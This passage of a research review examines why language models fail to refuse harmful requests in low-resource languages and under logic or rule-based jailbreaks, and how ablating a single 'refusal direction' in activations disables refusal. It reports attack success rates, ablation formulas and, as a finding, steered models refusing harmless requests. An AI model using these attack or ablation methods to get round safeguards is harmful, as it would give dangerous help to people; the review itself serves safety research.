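ChatGPT's apparently steady rise in unsafe answers depends heavily on Bengali, in which it answered 28.3% of requests unsafely. The other two low-resource languages, Swahili and Javanese, averaged only about 8.3%, which is below the medium-resource average. GPT-4's rise depends less on Bengali, because Swahili and Javanese still averaged about 8.9%, twice its medium-resource figure. With only three languages in each group, though, one unusual language can create or hide the pattern.

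The gap between these rates and the 79% comes partly from how successes are counted. If we count a request as a success when it worked in any of Deng and colleagues' three low-resource languages, GPT-4's rate rises from 10.2% to 22.9%. The choice of languages probably explains much of the rest. Deng and colleagues class Bengali as low-resource, while Yong and colleagues put it in their middle group, and Deng and colleagues' main test did not include Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong or Guarani. The two studies agree well on the languages they both tested, even though they used different requests and translation methods. GPT-4's rate in Bengali was 12.7% in Deng and colleagues' study and 13.3% in Yong and colleagues', and its rate in Mandarin was 3.5% in the first and 2.7% in the second.

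Deng and colleagues ran a preliminary test in 30 languages, using 15 requests from OpenAI's GPT-4 report that were designed to get past safeguards. ChatGPT's rate of unsafe answers rose from about 11% in high-resource languages to 55% in low-resource ones. Shen, Tan and colleagues likewise found in *The Language Barrier* that models gave unsafe answers much more often when the same malicious prompt was in a lower-resource language.

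Deng and colleagues then tried to reduce the gap by fine-tuning ChatGPT on 50 English examples and their translations into the nine other languages. Of these 500 examples, 30% dealt with unsafe requests. The average unsafe rate outside English fell from 10.2% to 4.0%. The mismatched generalisation hypothesis predicts this drop, but the baseline was ChatGPT before this fine-tuning, so more refusal training in English alone might have achieved some of it. In a separate comparison, a larger share of safety examples made the model safer but less accurate on general tests.

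### Ten languages and six newer models

When Deng and colleagues put an adversarial role-play instruction in English before the translated requests, the resource level of the language made much less difference to the unsafe rate. When they also translated the instruction, ChatGPT's unsafe rate fell from 80.9% to 58.7%, and it fell most in the low-resource languages. They suggest that ChatGPT didn't fully understand the instruction in these languages. If so, its poor language skills gave it some protection.

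Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested this more broadly in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, with two commercial and four open models in ten languages. They used the AdvBench requests and 200 from HarmBench, first unaltered and then with two attacks. One attack turned each request into a formula in symbolic logic. The other surrounded the request with rules that discourage refusal and a string of characters optimised for GPT-4o.

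The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers on HarmBench, averaged from the results for each language in a group. "High" covers English, Spanish, German and Chinese, and "low" covers Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

| Model | Plain, high | Plain, low | Logic, high | Logic, low | Rules, high | Rules, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 5.8 | 56.1 | 59.8 | 21.4 | 52.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 8.4 | 14.7 | 22.5 | 25.5 |
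| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.1 | 36.3 | 69.5 | 27.2 | 94.9 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.8 | 30.2 | 53.5 | 38.5 | 97.3 | 80.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.8 | 49.7 | 64.5 | 37.5 | 92.9 | 71.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0 | 40.2 | 60.1 | 43.2 | 42.9 | 84.8 |

On plain requests, the two commercial models gave unsafe answers at almost the same rate in high- and low-resource languages, while the open models gave them about 2.5 to 8 times as often in low-resource languages. Model size doesn't seem to fully explain the difference, because Llama-3.1-70B still had a large gap between the two groups of languages.

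Atil and colleagues also found that models tended to be less safe in languages where they were less accurate on general tests (a rank correlation of −0.70). So the amount of training text in a language may matter mostly because it affects how well the model learns the language.

Atil and colleagues conclude that the pattern reverses under attack, when high-resource languages become more vulnerable than low-resource ones. Across all the models, English was the safest language for plain requests but the least safe for requests in symbolic logic. Telugu was the third least safe for plain requests but the safest under both attacks. They suggest that models are better at interpreting an unusual prompt in a language they know well, which matches the result when Deng and colleagues translated the role-play instruction.

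Only the open models showed this reversal. Both Qwen models and the smaller Llama reversed under both attacks, but Llama-3.1-70B reversed only under the logic attack. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did not reverse under either. With the added rules, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 15% of the HarmBench requests in English and 82% in Bengali, compared with 4% and 8% for plain requests. A small gap between languages on plain requests therefore doesn't guarantee that a model is equally hard to attack in every language.

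The rules never worked on Claude Sonnet 4 in English, where the model often pointed out the attempt at manipulation, but they worked on 44% to 48% of the requests in Chinese, Turkish and Swahili. Its protection against this attack seems to have been specific to English, rather than gradually weaker in languages with less available text.

In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a systematic review of 50 studies, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) write that Atil and colleagues' results show low-resource languages remain more vulnerable to both attacks. That is roughly true of the commercial models but contradicts Atil and colleagues' own conclusion about the models as a group.

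The review also explains the failures somewhat differently from Yong and colleagues. Most of the studies it covers attribute them to pretraining, in which models learn too little about some languages for safety training to carry over to them. According to Lemofouet and colleagues' summary of work by Shen and colleagues, safety training mainly helps in languages that are already well represented in the pretraining data. Mismatched generalisation requires a model that understands the request, whereas on this account the model's understanding may itself be too weak.

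Both explanations could be right, but for different languages. GPT-4 seems to have understood many of the Zulu requests, because its answers were on topic, but it often couldn't make sense of the Hmong ones. Adding examples of refusals in Zulu to the training data might therefore fix the Zulu failures, but doing the same for Hmong would probably help less.

Mixing languages within a single prompt also weakens refusal. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which mixed-language prompts got past GPT-3.5's safeguards on 67% of requests and GPT-4's on 40%. They point out that people in much of Africa mix languages in normal conversation, so someone could trigger this failure without intending an attack.

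### Incoherent replies, poor translations and weak judges

Counting every reply without a refusal as compliance would greatly exaggerate the danger in some languages. By that standard, GPT-4 complied with 95% of Yong and colleagues' Hmong requests, but only 29% of its replies were harmful answers. Yong and colleagues, Deng and colleagues, and Atil and colleagues all avoid this mistake by labelling incoherent or irrelevant replies separately.

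A separate label for invalid replies can create the opposite problem, because a model that produces nonsense gets a low unsafe rate and looks safe. Atil and colleagues write that they discard invalid replies, but all their HarmBench rates are multiples of 0.5%, as they would be if each were a share of all 200 requests. Invalid replies therefore seem to count the same as refusals, and some of the apparent safety of low-resource languages under attack may just be incoherence. For example, Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 17% of the plain requests in Swahili but only 12% of those in symbolic logic, and the logic attack is unlikely to have made the model more careful. Yong and colleagues' reporting is better because it gives separate rates for harmful answers, refusals and unclear replies.

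Poor translation can bias the results in either direction. It can turn a harmful request into a vague or harmless one, which a model would be right to answer, or make the request so confusing that the model gives a useless reply. For example, GPT-4 sometimes took "script" in requests for computer code to mean the script of a play.

To measure the effect of translation errors, Deng and colleagues ran the same test on ChatGPT with machine translations and with translations by native speakers. The average unsafe rate was 11.2% with machine translation and 10.2% with human translation, so translation errors can't explain much of the gap in those nine languages. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested several commercial models in multi-turn conversations. Jailbreaks succeeded least often in the two African languages with the worst machine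 translations. Success rates rose when native speakers corrected the prompts and continued the conversations themselves (from 46% to 58% in isiXhosa, for example). Studies that rely on machine translation may therefore underestimate the danger in the languages it handles worst.

Even a perfect translation of an English benchmark covers only the harms its English-speaking writers thought of. Lemofouet and colleagues note that most multilingual safety tests still start from translated English requests, and that African languages have especially few tests of their own. They cite a study in which OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, writing in Hausa, described toxic local products as safe for people. A translated list of requests about weapons and fraud would be unlikely to reveal this failure.

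Judging the replies is difficult because few researchers can read all the languages they test. Deng and colleagues translated the replies into English and had GPT-4 judge them. In the preliminary test, GPT-4 agreed closely with human judges (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But the humans read the same machine translations as GPT-4, so this check couldn't detect replies whose meaning had changed in translation. Yong and colleagues judged the replies by hand, but they also worked from translations.

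Atil and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each reply in its original language, because it had been more accurate that way in their early tests. To check its labels, they asked native speakers to annotate 100 replies per language. They report agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) of 0.86 for English, 0.82 for Spanish, and between 0.70 and 0.76 for the other languages they checked, with Bengali the lowest. They had not yet found a Swahili speaker, so they did not check the Swahili labels this way.

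Llama-3.1-8B answered 6% of plain requests in English and 54% in Bengali. Errors in judging the responses are very unlikely to explain a gap that large. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 12 of 200 plain requests in English (6%) and 3 of 200 in Bengali (1.5%). Judging errors could easily explain this difference, so it is not good evidence that Claude is safer in Bengali.

### How far the gap has closed

On plain requests, the gap in leading commercial models has become much smaller since 2023. Yong and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the 520 AdvBench requests, and Atil and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the same set, so we can compare the two models, although the judges were different. In Bengali, harmful answers fell from 13.3% to 0.8%, and GPT-4o stayed below 1% in all ten languages tested. However, developers have had years to train on AdvBench, and GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 8% of HarmBench requests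 in Bengali, which suggests that the improvement is smaller on other requests. Atil and colleagues also didn't test any of the four languages in which GPT-4 had failed most often.

The open models do much worse. Some gave unsafe answers to around half of the plain HarmBench requests in Bengali or Telugu, and anyone can download and run these models without the filters that companies add to their own products.

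Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, includes more recent figures. Anthropic tested the model on single requests in 16 areas of its usage policy and in seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Without any standing instructions, the model responded harmlessly to 94.7% of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. With the instructions it receives on Anthropic's consumer website, it responded harmlessly to 99.5% of harmful requests and refused 0.3% of harmless ones. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it applies to the finished product.

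These rates combine all seven languages, and Anthropic doesn't give a separate figure for each. On the consumer website, 0.47% of the responses were harmful. If Anthropic used the same number of requests in each language, the rate in any one language could be at most 7 × 0.47%, or about 3.3%, which would happen only if all the harmful responses were in that language. So the gap among the seven languages can't be large in that setting.

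For the model without standing instructions, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 37%, which rules out very little. The real figure is probably much lower, since Anthropic attributes most of the model's shortfall against Claude Opus 5 to questions about illegal drugs. It graded these strictly, marking down many replies that discouraged drug use but included practical details. But developers building on this version can't tell from the published results whether it is weaker in Hindi than in English.

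The choice of languages is a bigger limitation. Of the languages tested, Yong and colleagues class Arabic, Hindi and Mandarin as high-resource, Deng and colleagues class Korean as medium-resource, and French and Russian are among the most common on the web. The test included no language from sub-Saharan Africa. It also left out Yong and colleagues' four low-resource languages, as well as Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, where the open models did badly. The results show that Claude refuses reliably in several major languages on Anthropic's website, but not whether it does so in the languages where researchers have found the worst failures.

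Anthropic has already replaced this model with one it announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The open models of 2026 vary in how reliably they refuse translated requests, but Qwen3.5-27B had a near-zero rate in Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, so even an open model can refuse reliably in translation, at least in the languages that developers and testers have covered.

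## Intervention experiments: one direction that switches refusal on and off

Behavioural tests can show that a model refuses requests about fraud, weapons and harassment, but not whether it uses one mechanism for all of them or a separate one for each subject. Arditi and colleagues investigated this by changing the models' activations. They first searched for the individual neurons and attention heads that contribute most to refusal. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, an April 2024 preview of their paper, they write that the search gave them the rough outline of a circuit but little insight.

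Researchers then tested a simpler hypothesis, that many kinds of harmful request push a model's activations along the same direction and the model refuses when the activations extend far enough along it. If so, removing that direction from the activations should stop refusals, and adding it should cause them.

### Finding the direction

Arditi and colleagues collected 128 harmful requests from several public test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general-purpose set of instructions. They ran each request through the model and recorded the residual stream at every layer and every post-instruction token. For each layer $\ell$ and token position $i$, they then subtracted one average from the other:

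$$r_i^{(\ell)} = \mu_i^{(\ell)} - \nu_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation on the harmful requests and $\nu$ is the average on the harmless ones.

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share on average, such as the chat template and the English language, but keeps every average difference. The sets probably differ in more than harmfulness. Alpaca's requests are about everyday matters like reading lists and education, so $r$ may also contain differences in topic or style. The averages can't show which part of the difference affects refusal, so the researchers had to test the vectors by intervening.

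Each combination of layer and post-instruction token gives a candidate vector, so Llama-3 8B, with 32 layers and five such tokens, has 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on a further 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, measuring how much probability the model gave to typical first words of a refusal. They kept only vectors that made refusal likely on harmless requests when added and left the model's predictions on those requests almost unchanged when removed. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a vector might work just by blocking a particular word, such as "I". From the remaining vectors, they chose the one whose removal most reduced the probability of refusal on harmful requests.

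This selection step matters a lot. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) repeated the procedure on Llama-3.1-8B, which refused 99% of harmful requests before the intervention. Ablating the selected vector removed refusal and preserved the model's general abilities. Ablating other candidates damaged those abilities and left some refusals in place, even though these vectors also separated harmful from harmless requests on average.

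The effect of steering also depends on which examples researchers contrast to find the direction. The preview describes 2023 work in which Rimsky and colleagues extracted a refusal direction from pairs of multiple-choice answers. Steering with it changed the model's multiple-choice answers but did not stop the model from refusing when it wrote freely.

### Addition and ablation

To add the direction, Arditi and colleagues replaced each activation $x$ with

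$$x' = x + r$$

at the layer where they had found $r$, and at every token position. To ablate it, they first scaled $r$ to length 1, giving the unit vector $\hat{r}$, and then subtracted the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$x' = x - (\hat{r}^\top x)\,\hat{r}$$

The term in brackets is the projection of $x$ onto the direction. They removed this component at every layer and position because a later layer could otherwise write it back into the residual stream.

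With the two-number direction (0.6, 0.8) again as the unit vector, the activation (5, 10) has a projection of 5 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.8 = 11. Ablation subtracts 11 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6.6, 8.8), which leaves (−1.6, 1.2). The new projection is −1.6 × 0.6 + 1.2 × 0.8 = 0, so nothing remains along the direction. The part of the activation at right angles to it is unchanged.

Suppose the original difference $r$ was (3, 4), which has length 5 and points the same way. Adding it to (−1.6, 1.2) gives (1.4, 5.2), which has a projection of 5. Adding $r$ to any activation raises its projection by the length of $r$.

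Ablation is not the exact reverse of addition. Since $r$ is the difference between the two averages, adding it to the average harmless activation gives the average harmful one ($\nu + r = \mu$). At the layer and position where the researchers found $r$, addition therefore supplies every average difference between the two sets, including any in topic and style. Ablation sets the projection onto $r$ to zero, which may not be its usual value on harmless requests. Ablation can therefore also disrupt how the model processes harmless requests, which is why the check on the model's predictions was necessary.

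Ablation is the more informative of the two operations. In Llama-3 8B, it removes only one of the 4,096 dimensions in each activation. If the model had several independent ways of triggering a refusal, removing one direction would probably leave some of them working.

### Results on 13 models

Arditi and colleagues tested chat models from five families: four Qwen, two Yi, two Gemma, three Llama-2 and two Llama-3. They ablated the direction in each model and then gave the model the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, the benchmark whose requests Andriushchenko and Flammarion rephrased in the past tense. Refusals fell sharply in all 13 models. Llama-3 8B, for example, refused 95 of the requests before ablation and one after. Llama Guard 2 also judged far more of the replies unsafe, so the models were not just producing garbled text.

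In the opposite test, the researchers added the direction while the models responded to 100 harmless requests from Alpaca, and the models refused requests they would normally answer. The preview gives examples from Gemma 7B, using a version of the intervention that set the projection onto the direction to its average value on harmful requests. When asked why gamification is important in education, the model replied that gamification could be addictive and should not be used in teaching. It also declined to list five books about machine learning, saying that machine learning can be used for malicious purposes.

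Earlier work had produced a much weaker effect. The preview cites a 2023 study by Zou and colleagues in which adding a harmfulness direction to Vicuna 13B raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. That study did not report using the direction to prevent refusals, so that was the newer part of Arditi and colleagues' result.

An intervention that damages a model badly enough will also stop it from refusing, so Arditi and colleagues checked whether ablation had affected other abilities. They compared the largest model in each family with and without the direction on four standard benchmarks. On three of them, MMLU (general knowledge), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), most scores changed by less than one point, and some went up. Llama-3 70B's MMLU score went from 79.9 to 79.8.

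The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Scores fell for all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that some TruthfulQA questions concern misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. Removing the direction therefore seems to make the models slightly less cautious in answers that are not refusals.

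Intervening on a small number of neurons, instead of on a direction, can also disable much of refusal, though the effect varies between models. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) silenced 0.1% of MLP activations in eight newer Llama and Qwen models. On the same 100 requests, refusals fell by more than half in six of the eight. They fell from 87% to 2% in Qwen2.5-7B but only from 90% to 58% in Qwen2.5-3B.

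Not all of the lost refusals became harmful answers. A second judge scored the replies from 0 (refused) to 1 (compliant), and these scores rose by an average of only 6% for the Llama models and 31% for the Qwen models. Many of the Llama replies that no longer contained a refusal probably offered little to someone seeking harmful help.

The single-direction account may not fit reasoning models as well. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) reduced OLMo-3-7B's refusal rate from 25% to zero by ablating a refusal direction. But Reblitz-Richardson also found that in gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open reasoning model, the written reasoning could lead the model to refuse or to comply. A decision that develops over many tokens may be harder to control with one fixed vector. Arditi and colleagues had warned that their finding might not hold for future models, and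 none of the 13 they tested was a reasoning model of this kind.

### A shared control point for ten kinds of harm

JailbreakBench has 10 requests in each of 10 categories. Llama-3 8B refused 95 of the 100 requests before ablation, so it must have refused at least five in every category. After ablation it refused only one request in total. Refusals in all ten categories, including malware, fraud, harassment and physical harm, must therefore have depended on the same direction, at least in this model.

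This is good evidence that refusals of many kinds of request depend on a shared control point in the model's computation. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) intervened on small sets of features and found a similar but less uniform pattern. Some features were common to several of the seven harm categories tested, but the intervention had a stronger effect on some categories than on others.

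The ablation experiment doesn't show that a model trained to refuse one kind of harm will refuse the others, because the 128 harmful requests used to compute the direction already covered many subjects. Averaging them tends to keep what they have in common and dilute what is specific to any one subject. A direction computed from a single kind of request may work much less well. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found that on Gemma-2-9B, ten of their eleven single-category directions each removed fewer than 5% of refusals across a mixed test set, compared with 76% for a direction from a varied pool.

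Even a single-category vector that worked across every category would not settle the question about training. Both kinds of vector come from a finished model, which its developers had probably trained to refuse requests in all of these categories. The shared direction could have arisen in at least two ways. The model may have learned from a few kinds of harm to refuse harmful requests in general, or it may have learned to recognise each kind separately, with all of them triggering the same response. Ablation would stop refusal across every category in either case.

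A fire alarm has the same ambiguity. If every smoke detector in a building rings the same bell, cutting the wire to the bell silences the alarm for every room, but it doesn't show whether each room needed its own detector or a few detectors cover the whole building. To find out which is true of a model, researchers would have to leave a category of harmful request out of refusal training and then test whether the model refuses it anyway.

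There is a plausible reason why separate lessons might end up sharing a direction. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, argues that the cause may be the repetitive wording of refusals in training data. For a harmful training request $i$ whose refusal begins with the token $t$, the gradient of the loss on that first token, taken at the model's last layer, is

$$g_i = W p_i - w_t$$

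where $w_t$ is the vector that the model uses to score the token $t$, and $W p_i$ is the average of all such vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives to each token. Training moves activations against the gradient, and so towards $w_t$. If every refusal in the data begins with "I", the term $w_t$ is identical for a request about fraud and a request about weapons. Both examples then push the model's activations in a similar direction, even if the model has learned nothing about what fraud and weapons have in common.

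Labunets measures how repetitive refusal openings are by dividing 1 by the share of refusals that begin with the most common token. The result is 1 if all refusals begin the same way, and 10 if they are split equally among ten different openings. In experiments on OLMo-2 1B, more varied openings spread the training signal over more directions, and ablating a single vector then removed less of the refusal behaviour. The experiments used one very small model and, in some cases, synthetic fine-tuning data, so it is unclear how much of the single-direction effect in larger models has the same cause. They show that a direction controlling refusal can partly reflect the form of the answers instead of a general concept of harm.

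However, Arditi and colleagues found that the refusal direction was already present in base models, which have been pretrained but not yet fine-tuned for chat. If pretraining already groups harmful requests together, refusal training could teach the model to refuse the whole group, and examples from a few categories might be enough to cover many more.

Reblitz-Richardson found a much weaker link in OLMo-3. The difference between harmful and harmless requests in the base model had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the final model's refusal direction (1 means the same direction, and 0 means at right angles). That was above the 0.07 or so expected by chance, but only about 2.4% (0.155²) of the squared length of the base model's difference lay along the later refusal direction. The two findings are compatible, because a base model's activations may separate harmful from harmless requests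 along the later direction even if most of the difference between them lies in other directions. But if OLMo-3 is typical, refusal training creates most of the refusal direction, and the existence of a precursor is little evidence of how many categories the training has to include.

### What the direction may stand for

Arditi and colleagues call their vector the refusal direction for convenience and make no claim about what it represents. They write in the preview that it might represent harm or danger, or nothing people can interpret. Their method can't determine which, because a difference between averages can mix harmfulness with refusal.

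The reasons Gemma gives for refusing harmless requests are only weak evidence that the vector represents harm. After the intervention, the model refused to discuss gamification and invented a danger to explain why. But models learn from refusals that usually cite harm or ethics, so a model that has begun to refuse for any reason is likely to continue with this kind of explanation.

A better test is to remove the direction and see which refusals remain. Joad and colleagues computed a direction from a varied pool of 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, then ablated it on two groups of refused requests. One group mostly involved safety or content policy, and the other consisted of tasks that were incomplete, impossible or beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, ablation removed 96% of refusals in the first group but only 25% in the second, so the direction in that model can't be a switch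 for every kind of refusal. The difference was much smaller in Qwen-7B, at 92% and 76%, so the same procedure may find somewhat different things in different models.

Some of a model's moral knowledge also seems to lie outside this direction. After Reblitz-Richardson ablated it in OLMo-3, the model no longer refused any of the test requests, but its score on moral judgements was nearly the same (0.73 with the direction, 0.75 without it). A probe could still read moral content from its activations with perfect accuracy. So the model kept at least some of the knowledge that we might expect refusal to depend on.

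Other work suggests that harmfulness and refusal are separate inside the model. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that they could extract a harmfulness direction from the tokens of the request and a refusal direction from the tokens after it. Arditi and colleagues took their candidate directions only from the tokens after the request, so their vector is more likely to be close to the decision to refuse, though it could still be a mixture of harmfulness and refusal.

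### Why a working switch can miss a request

In the ablation and addition experiments, researchers set the switch themselves, so the results don't show which requests turn it on. A model can have a single switch that works for every kind of harm and still miss a rephrased or translated request, if the new wording doesn't turn the switch on. The results are therefore compatible with GPT-4o answering most harmful requests in the past tense and Llama-3.1-8B answering half of them in Bengali.

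In a simplified example, a model refuses whenever the projection is above 8. A direct request has a projection of 11, as in the calculation above, so the model refuses it. The same request in the past tense has a projection of 4, so the model answers. Ablating the direction would still stop the model from refusing the direct request, and adding it would still make the model refuse harmless ones. Both of Arditi and colleagues' tests would succeed on this model despite its weakness to the past tense, because they change the projection directly and don't test whether rephrasing a harmful request lowers it.

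The addition test gives some reason to think that failures on reworded requests come from too low a projection rather than from a refusal that starts and is later overridden. An added vector can make Gemma refuse to recommend books, so the later parts of the model seem to produce a refusal for almost any subject once the projection is high enough. Arditi and colleagues also found lower projections when they appended adversarial strings to harmful requests. But the intervention adds a large vector at every token position, which no ordinary request does, and a model might respond differently to the weaker and more varied activations that real inputs produce.

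Arditi and colleagues say they do not fully understand how a request activates the direction. A measured fall in the projection would not show whether a model had failed to recognise harm, because that depends on what the direction represents. If it represents harmfulness, a low projection on a past-tense request suggests a recognition failure. But if it represents the decision to refuse, the model may have recognised the harm elsewhere in its activations and still not refused, which would be an action failure.

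## Geometric studies: whether refusal has one direction or several

Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one direction is enough to stop most refusals, but not that it is the only direction with this effect. Their averaging method gives only one vector at each layer and token position, and other vectors might have worked just as well.

### Searching for directions by optimisation

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched directly for other vectors. They kept the model fixed and adjusted a random vector by gradient descent to meet three goals: removing the vector should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it should barely change the replies to harmless requests.

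They ran this search on seven models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Ablating the optimised directions stopped refusal about as well as ablating the averaged ones, usually with less damage to other abilities. On TruthfulQA, where Arditi and colleagues had found the clearest side effect, the loss was about 40% smaller on average. The averaged direction therefore probably includes some general caution that refusal doesn't depend on.

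### Refusal cones

The researchers then searched for whole regions of vectors that control refusal. They looked for cones. A cone contains every vector you can make by adding up non-negative multiples of a few basis vectors:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \left\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\right\} \setminus \{0\}$$

Here $b_1, \dots, b_N$ are the basis vectors, $N$ is the dimension of the cone, and the last term leaves out the zero vector. If the basis vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the upper-right quarter of the plane. It contains (3, 1) but not (3, −1), which would need a negative multiple of the second basis vector. Wollschläger and colleagues rule out negative multiples because subtracting a vector that strengthens refusal could cancel the effect of the others. They also keep the basis vectors orthogonal (at right angles to each other) so the search can't return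 near-copies of one vector.

In an ideal refusal cone, every vector controls refusal. To test how close real cones came to this, Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 random vectors from each cone and ablated them one at a time. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, but the weakest vectors controlled refusal less well as the dimension rose. In Gemma 2 2B, the cone worked well up to four dimensions and clearly worse at five. Larger Qwen models supported more dimensions than smaller ones, perhaps because their residual streams are larger (5,120 numbers at each position in the 14B model, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5B model).

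Different vectors in a cone also seem to disable refusal for somewhat different requests. In Gemma 2 2B, trying a few vectors from the cone and keeping the best result for each request succeeded more often than sampling the same number of replies with a single direction. With many samples, the randomness of the replies mattered more than the choice of vector.

It is unclear whether reasoning models have similar cones. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) describes running the same search on Qwen3 models with reasoning mode off, because the search works on the first word of the reply.

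### Why orthogonal directions can still interact

It is tempting to conclude that a cone with four orthogonal basis vectors means four separate refusal mechanisms. Within a single layer, orthogonal directions don't affect each other. If $v$ and $r$ are orthogonal unit vectors, ablating $v$ leaves the projection onto $r$ unchanged:

$$r^\top\left(x - v\,(v^\top x)\right) = r^\top x$$

But later layers compute new outputs from the whole activation, so ablating $v$ can reduce the projection onto $r$ even though the two directions are at right angles. Suppose $v$ is (1, 0), $r$ is (0, 1) and the activation is (5, 3). The next layer adds half of the projection onto $v$ to the projection onto $r$, which normally rises from 3 to 5.5. If we ablate $v$ first, the projection onto $r$ stays at 3.

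Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction in real models. They searched for a refusal direction orthogonal to the averaged one, and ablating either of them reduced how strongly the other appeared in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if, at every layer $\ell$,

$$\cos(x^{(\ell)}, r) = \cos(x^{(\ell)}_{-v}, r) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(x^{(\ell)}, v) = \cos(x^{(\ell)}_{-r}, v)$$

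where $x^{(\ell)}_{-v}$ is the activation when the researchers ablate $v$ throughout the model. In other words, removing one direction doesn't change how strongly the other appears anywhere in the network. In practice the search only made these differences small, and only over the first 90% of the layers.

Several directions nearly met this condition and still controlled refusal much better than random vectors, though each new one was weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several of them together weakened refusal more than ablating one, and ablating four or more weakened it more than ablating the averaged direction. Combining averaged directions from different layers did not produce a similar gain.

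These results are the best evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism, but a direction found by optimisation might be one that the model hardly uses on real text. To check whether text could affect one of the independent directions, Wollschläger and colleagues optimised strings of characters to suppress it. The strings suppressed it and got past refusal 36% of the time. However, the researchers also optimised them to produce compliant replies, so we can't tell how much of that success came from suppressing this direction. In the search for directions, all the example answers and refusals came from models steered with the averaged direction. The researchers acknowledge that using the same targets throughout may have kept the search from finding more distinct mechanisms.

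### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues kept the averaging method but applied it separately to 11 kinds of refusal. Seven involved safety or content policy, such as refusals of hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. The other four involved requests that treated the model as a person, needed abilities it lacked, left out necessary information or had no definite answer. For each kind, they compared 32 prompts that the model should decline with 32 that it should answer.

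In Gemma-2-9B, the 11 directions were clearly different. Repeated samples of the same kind of refusal gave almost identical directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.97 to 0.99, so sampling noise can't explain the differences between kinds. The published similarities average 0.71 among the safety and content-policy directions, 0.64 among the other four, and 0.42 between the two groups. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes were the most alike, at 0.92. The direction for incomplete requests was almost at right angles to the one from XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal (−0.06).

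A clustering algorithm separated the same two groups. All four kinds in the smaller group came from one benchmark, CoCoNot, so part of the separation could reflect how its prompts were written. The direction for CoCoNot's safety requests fell in the safety group, which suggests that the kind of refusal matters more than the benchmark. But its average similarity to CoCoNot's other four directions was 0.64, compared with 0.38 for the remaining safety directions, so the benchmark probably has some effect.

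Subject matter doesn't seem to explain the differences either. Each kind of refusal covered many subjects, and Joad and colleagues also rewrote prompts so that the subject stayed the same but the reason for declining changed. After they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, steering with the new direction raised the number of refusals that cited inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two of the six rewritings did not have this effect.

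*Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) found much less variety within harm. The researchers trained a probe for each of 55 kinds of harmful request in Llama-3.1-8B. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the combined squared length of the 55 probe directions. But they trained each probe on only 10 harmful prompts and 10 harmless ones from Alpaca. If the Alpaca prompts differed in style from all the harmful ones, the 55 directions would share that difference too. New probes also remained accurate after the researchers removed the original directions, so one direction didn't contain everything that separated harmful prompts from harmless ones.

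### Different directions, a similar trade-off

The 11 directions differ, but adding any of them makes a model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. At high strengths, Gemma refused almost everything whichever direction Joad and colleagues added. This alone is weak evidence of how similar the directions are, because once a model refuses everything, they can't be compared by how well they make it refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

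The results at moderate strengths are more informative. With the direction for help with crimes at a strength of 30, Gemma refused 98% of harmful prompts and 66% of harmless ones. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person needed a strength of 60 to produce almost the same rates, 100% and 66%. The non-safety directions therefore seem to produce much the same trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless prompts, but at higher strengths. The test deliberately included many harmless prompts that Gemma normally refuses, so over-refusal would be lower in ordinary use.

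The other models had exceptions. In Qwen-7B, the direction for incomplete requests left refusal at about 50%, even at the strength at which nearly all the other directions made the model refuse almost everything.

The choice of direction also affected the reason a model gave for refusing. When the researchers steered Gemma with the direction for requests that treat it as a person, all its refusals cited its own nature or abilities, even though the requests were harmful. With most of the safety directions, its refusals mainly cited harm, law or ethics. Llama-3-8B was less consistent and often cited safety even with the non-safety directions.

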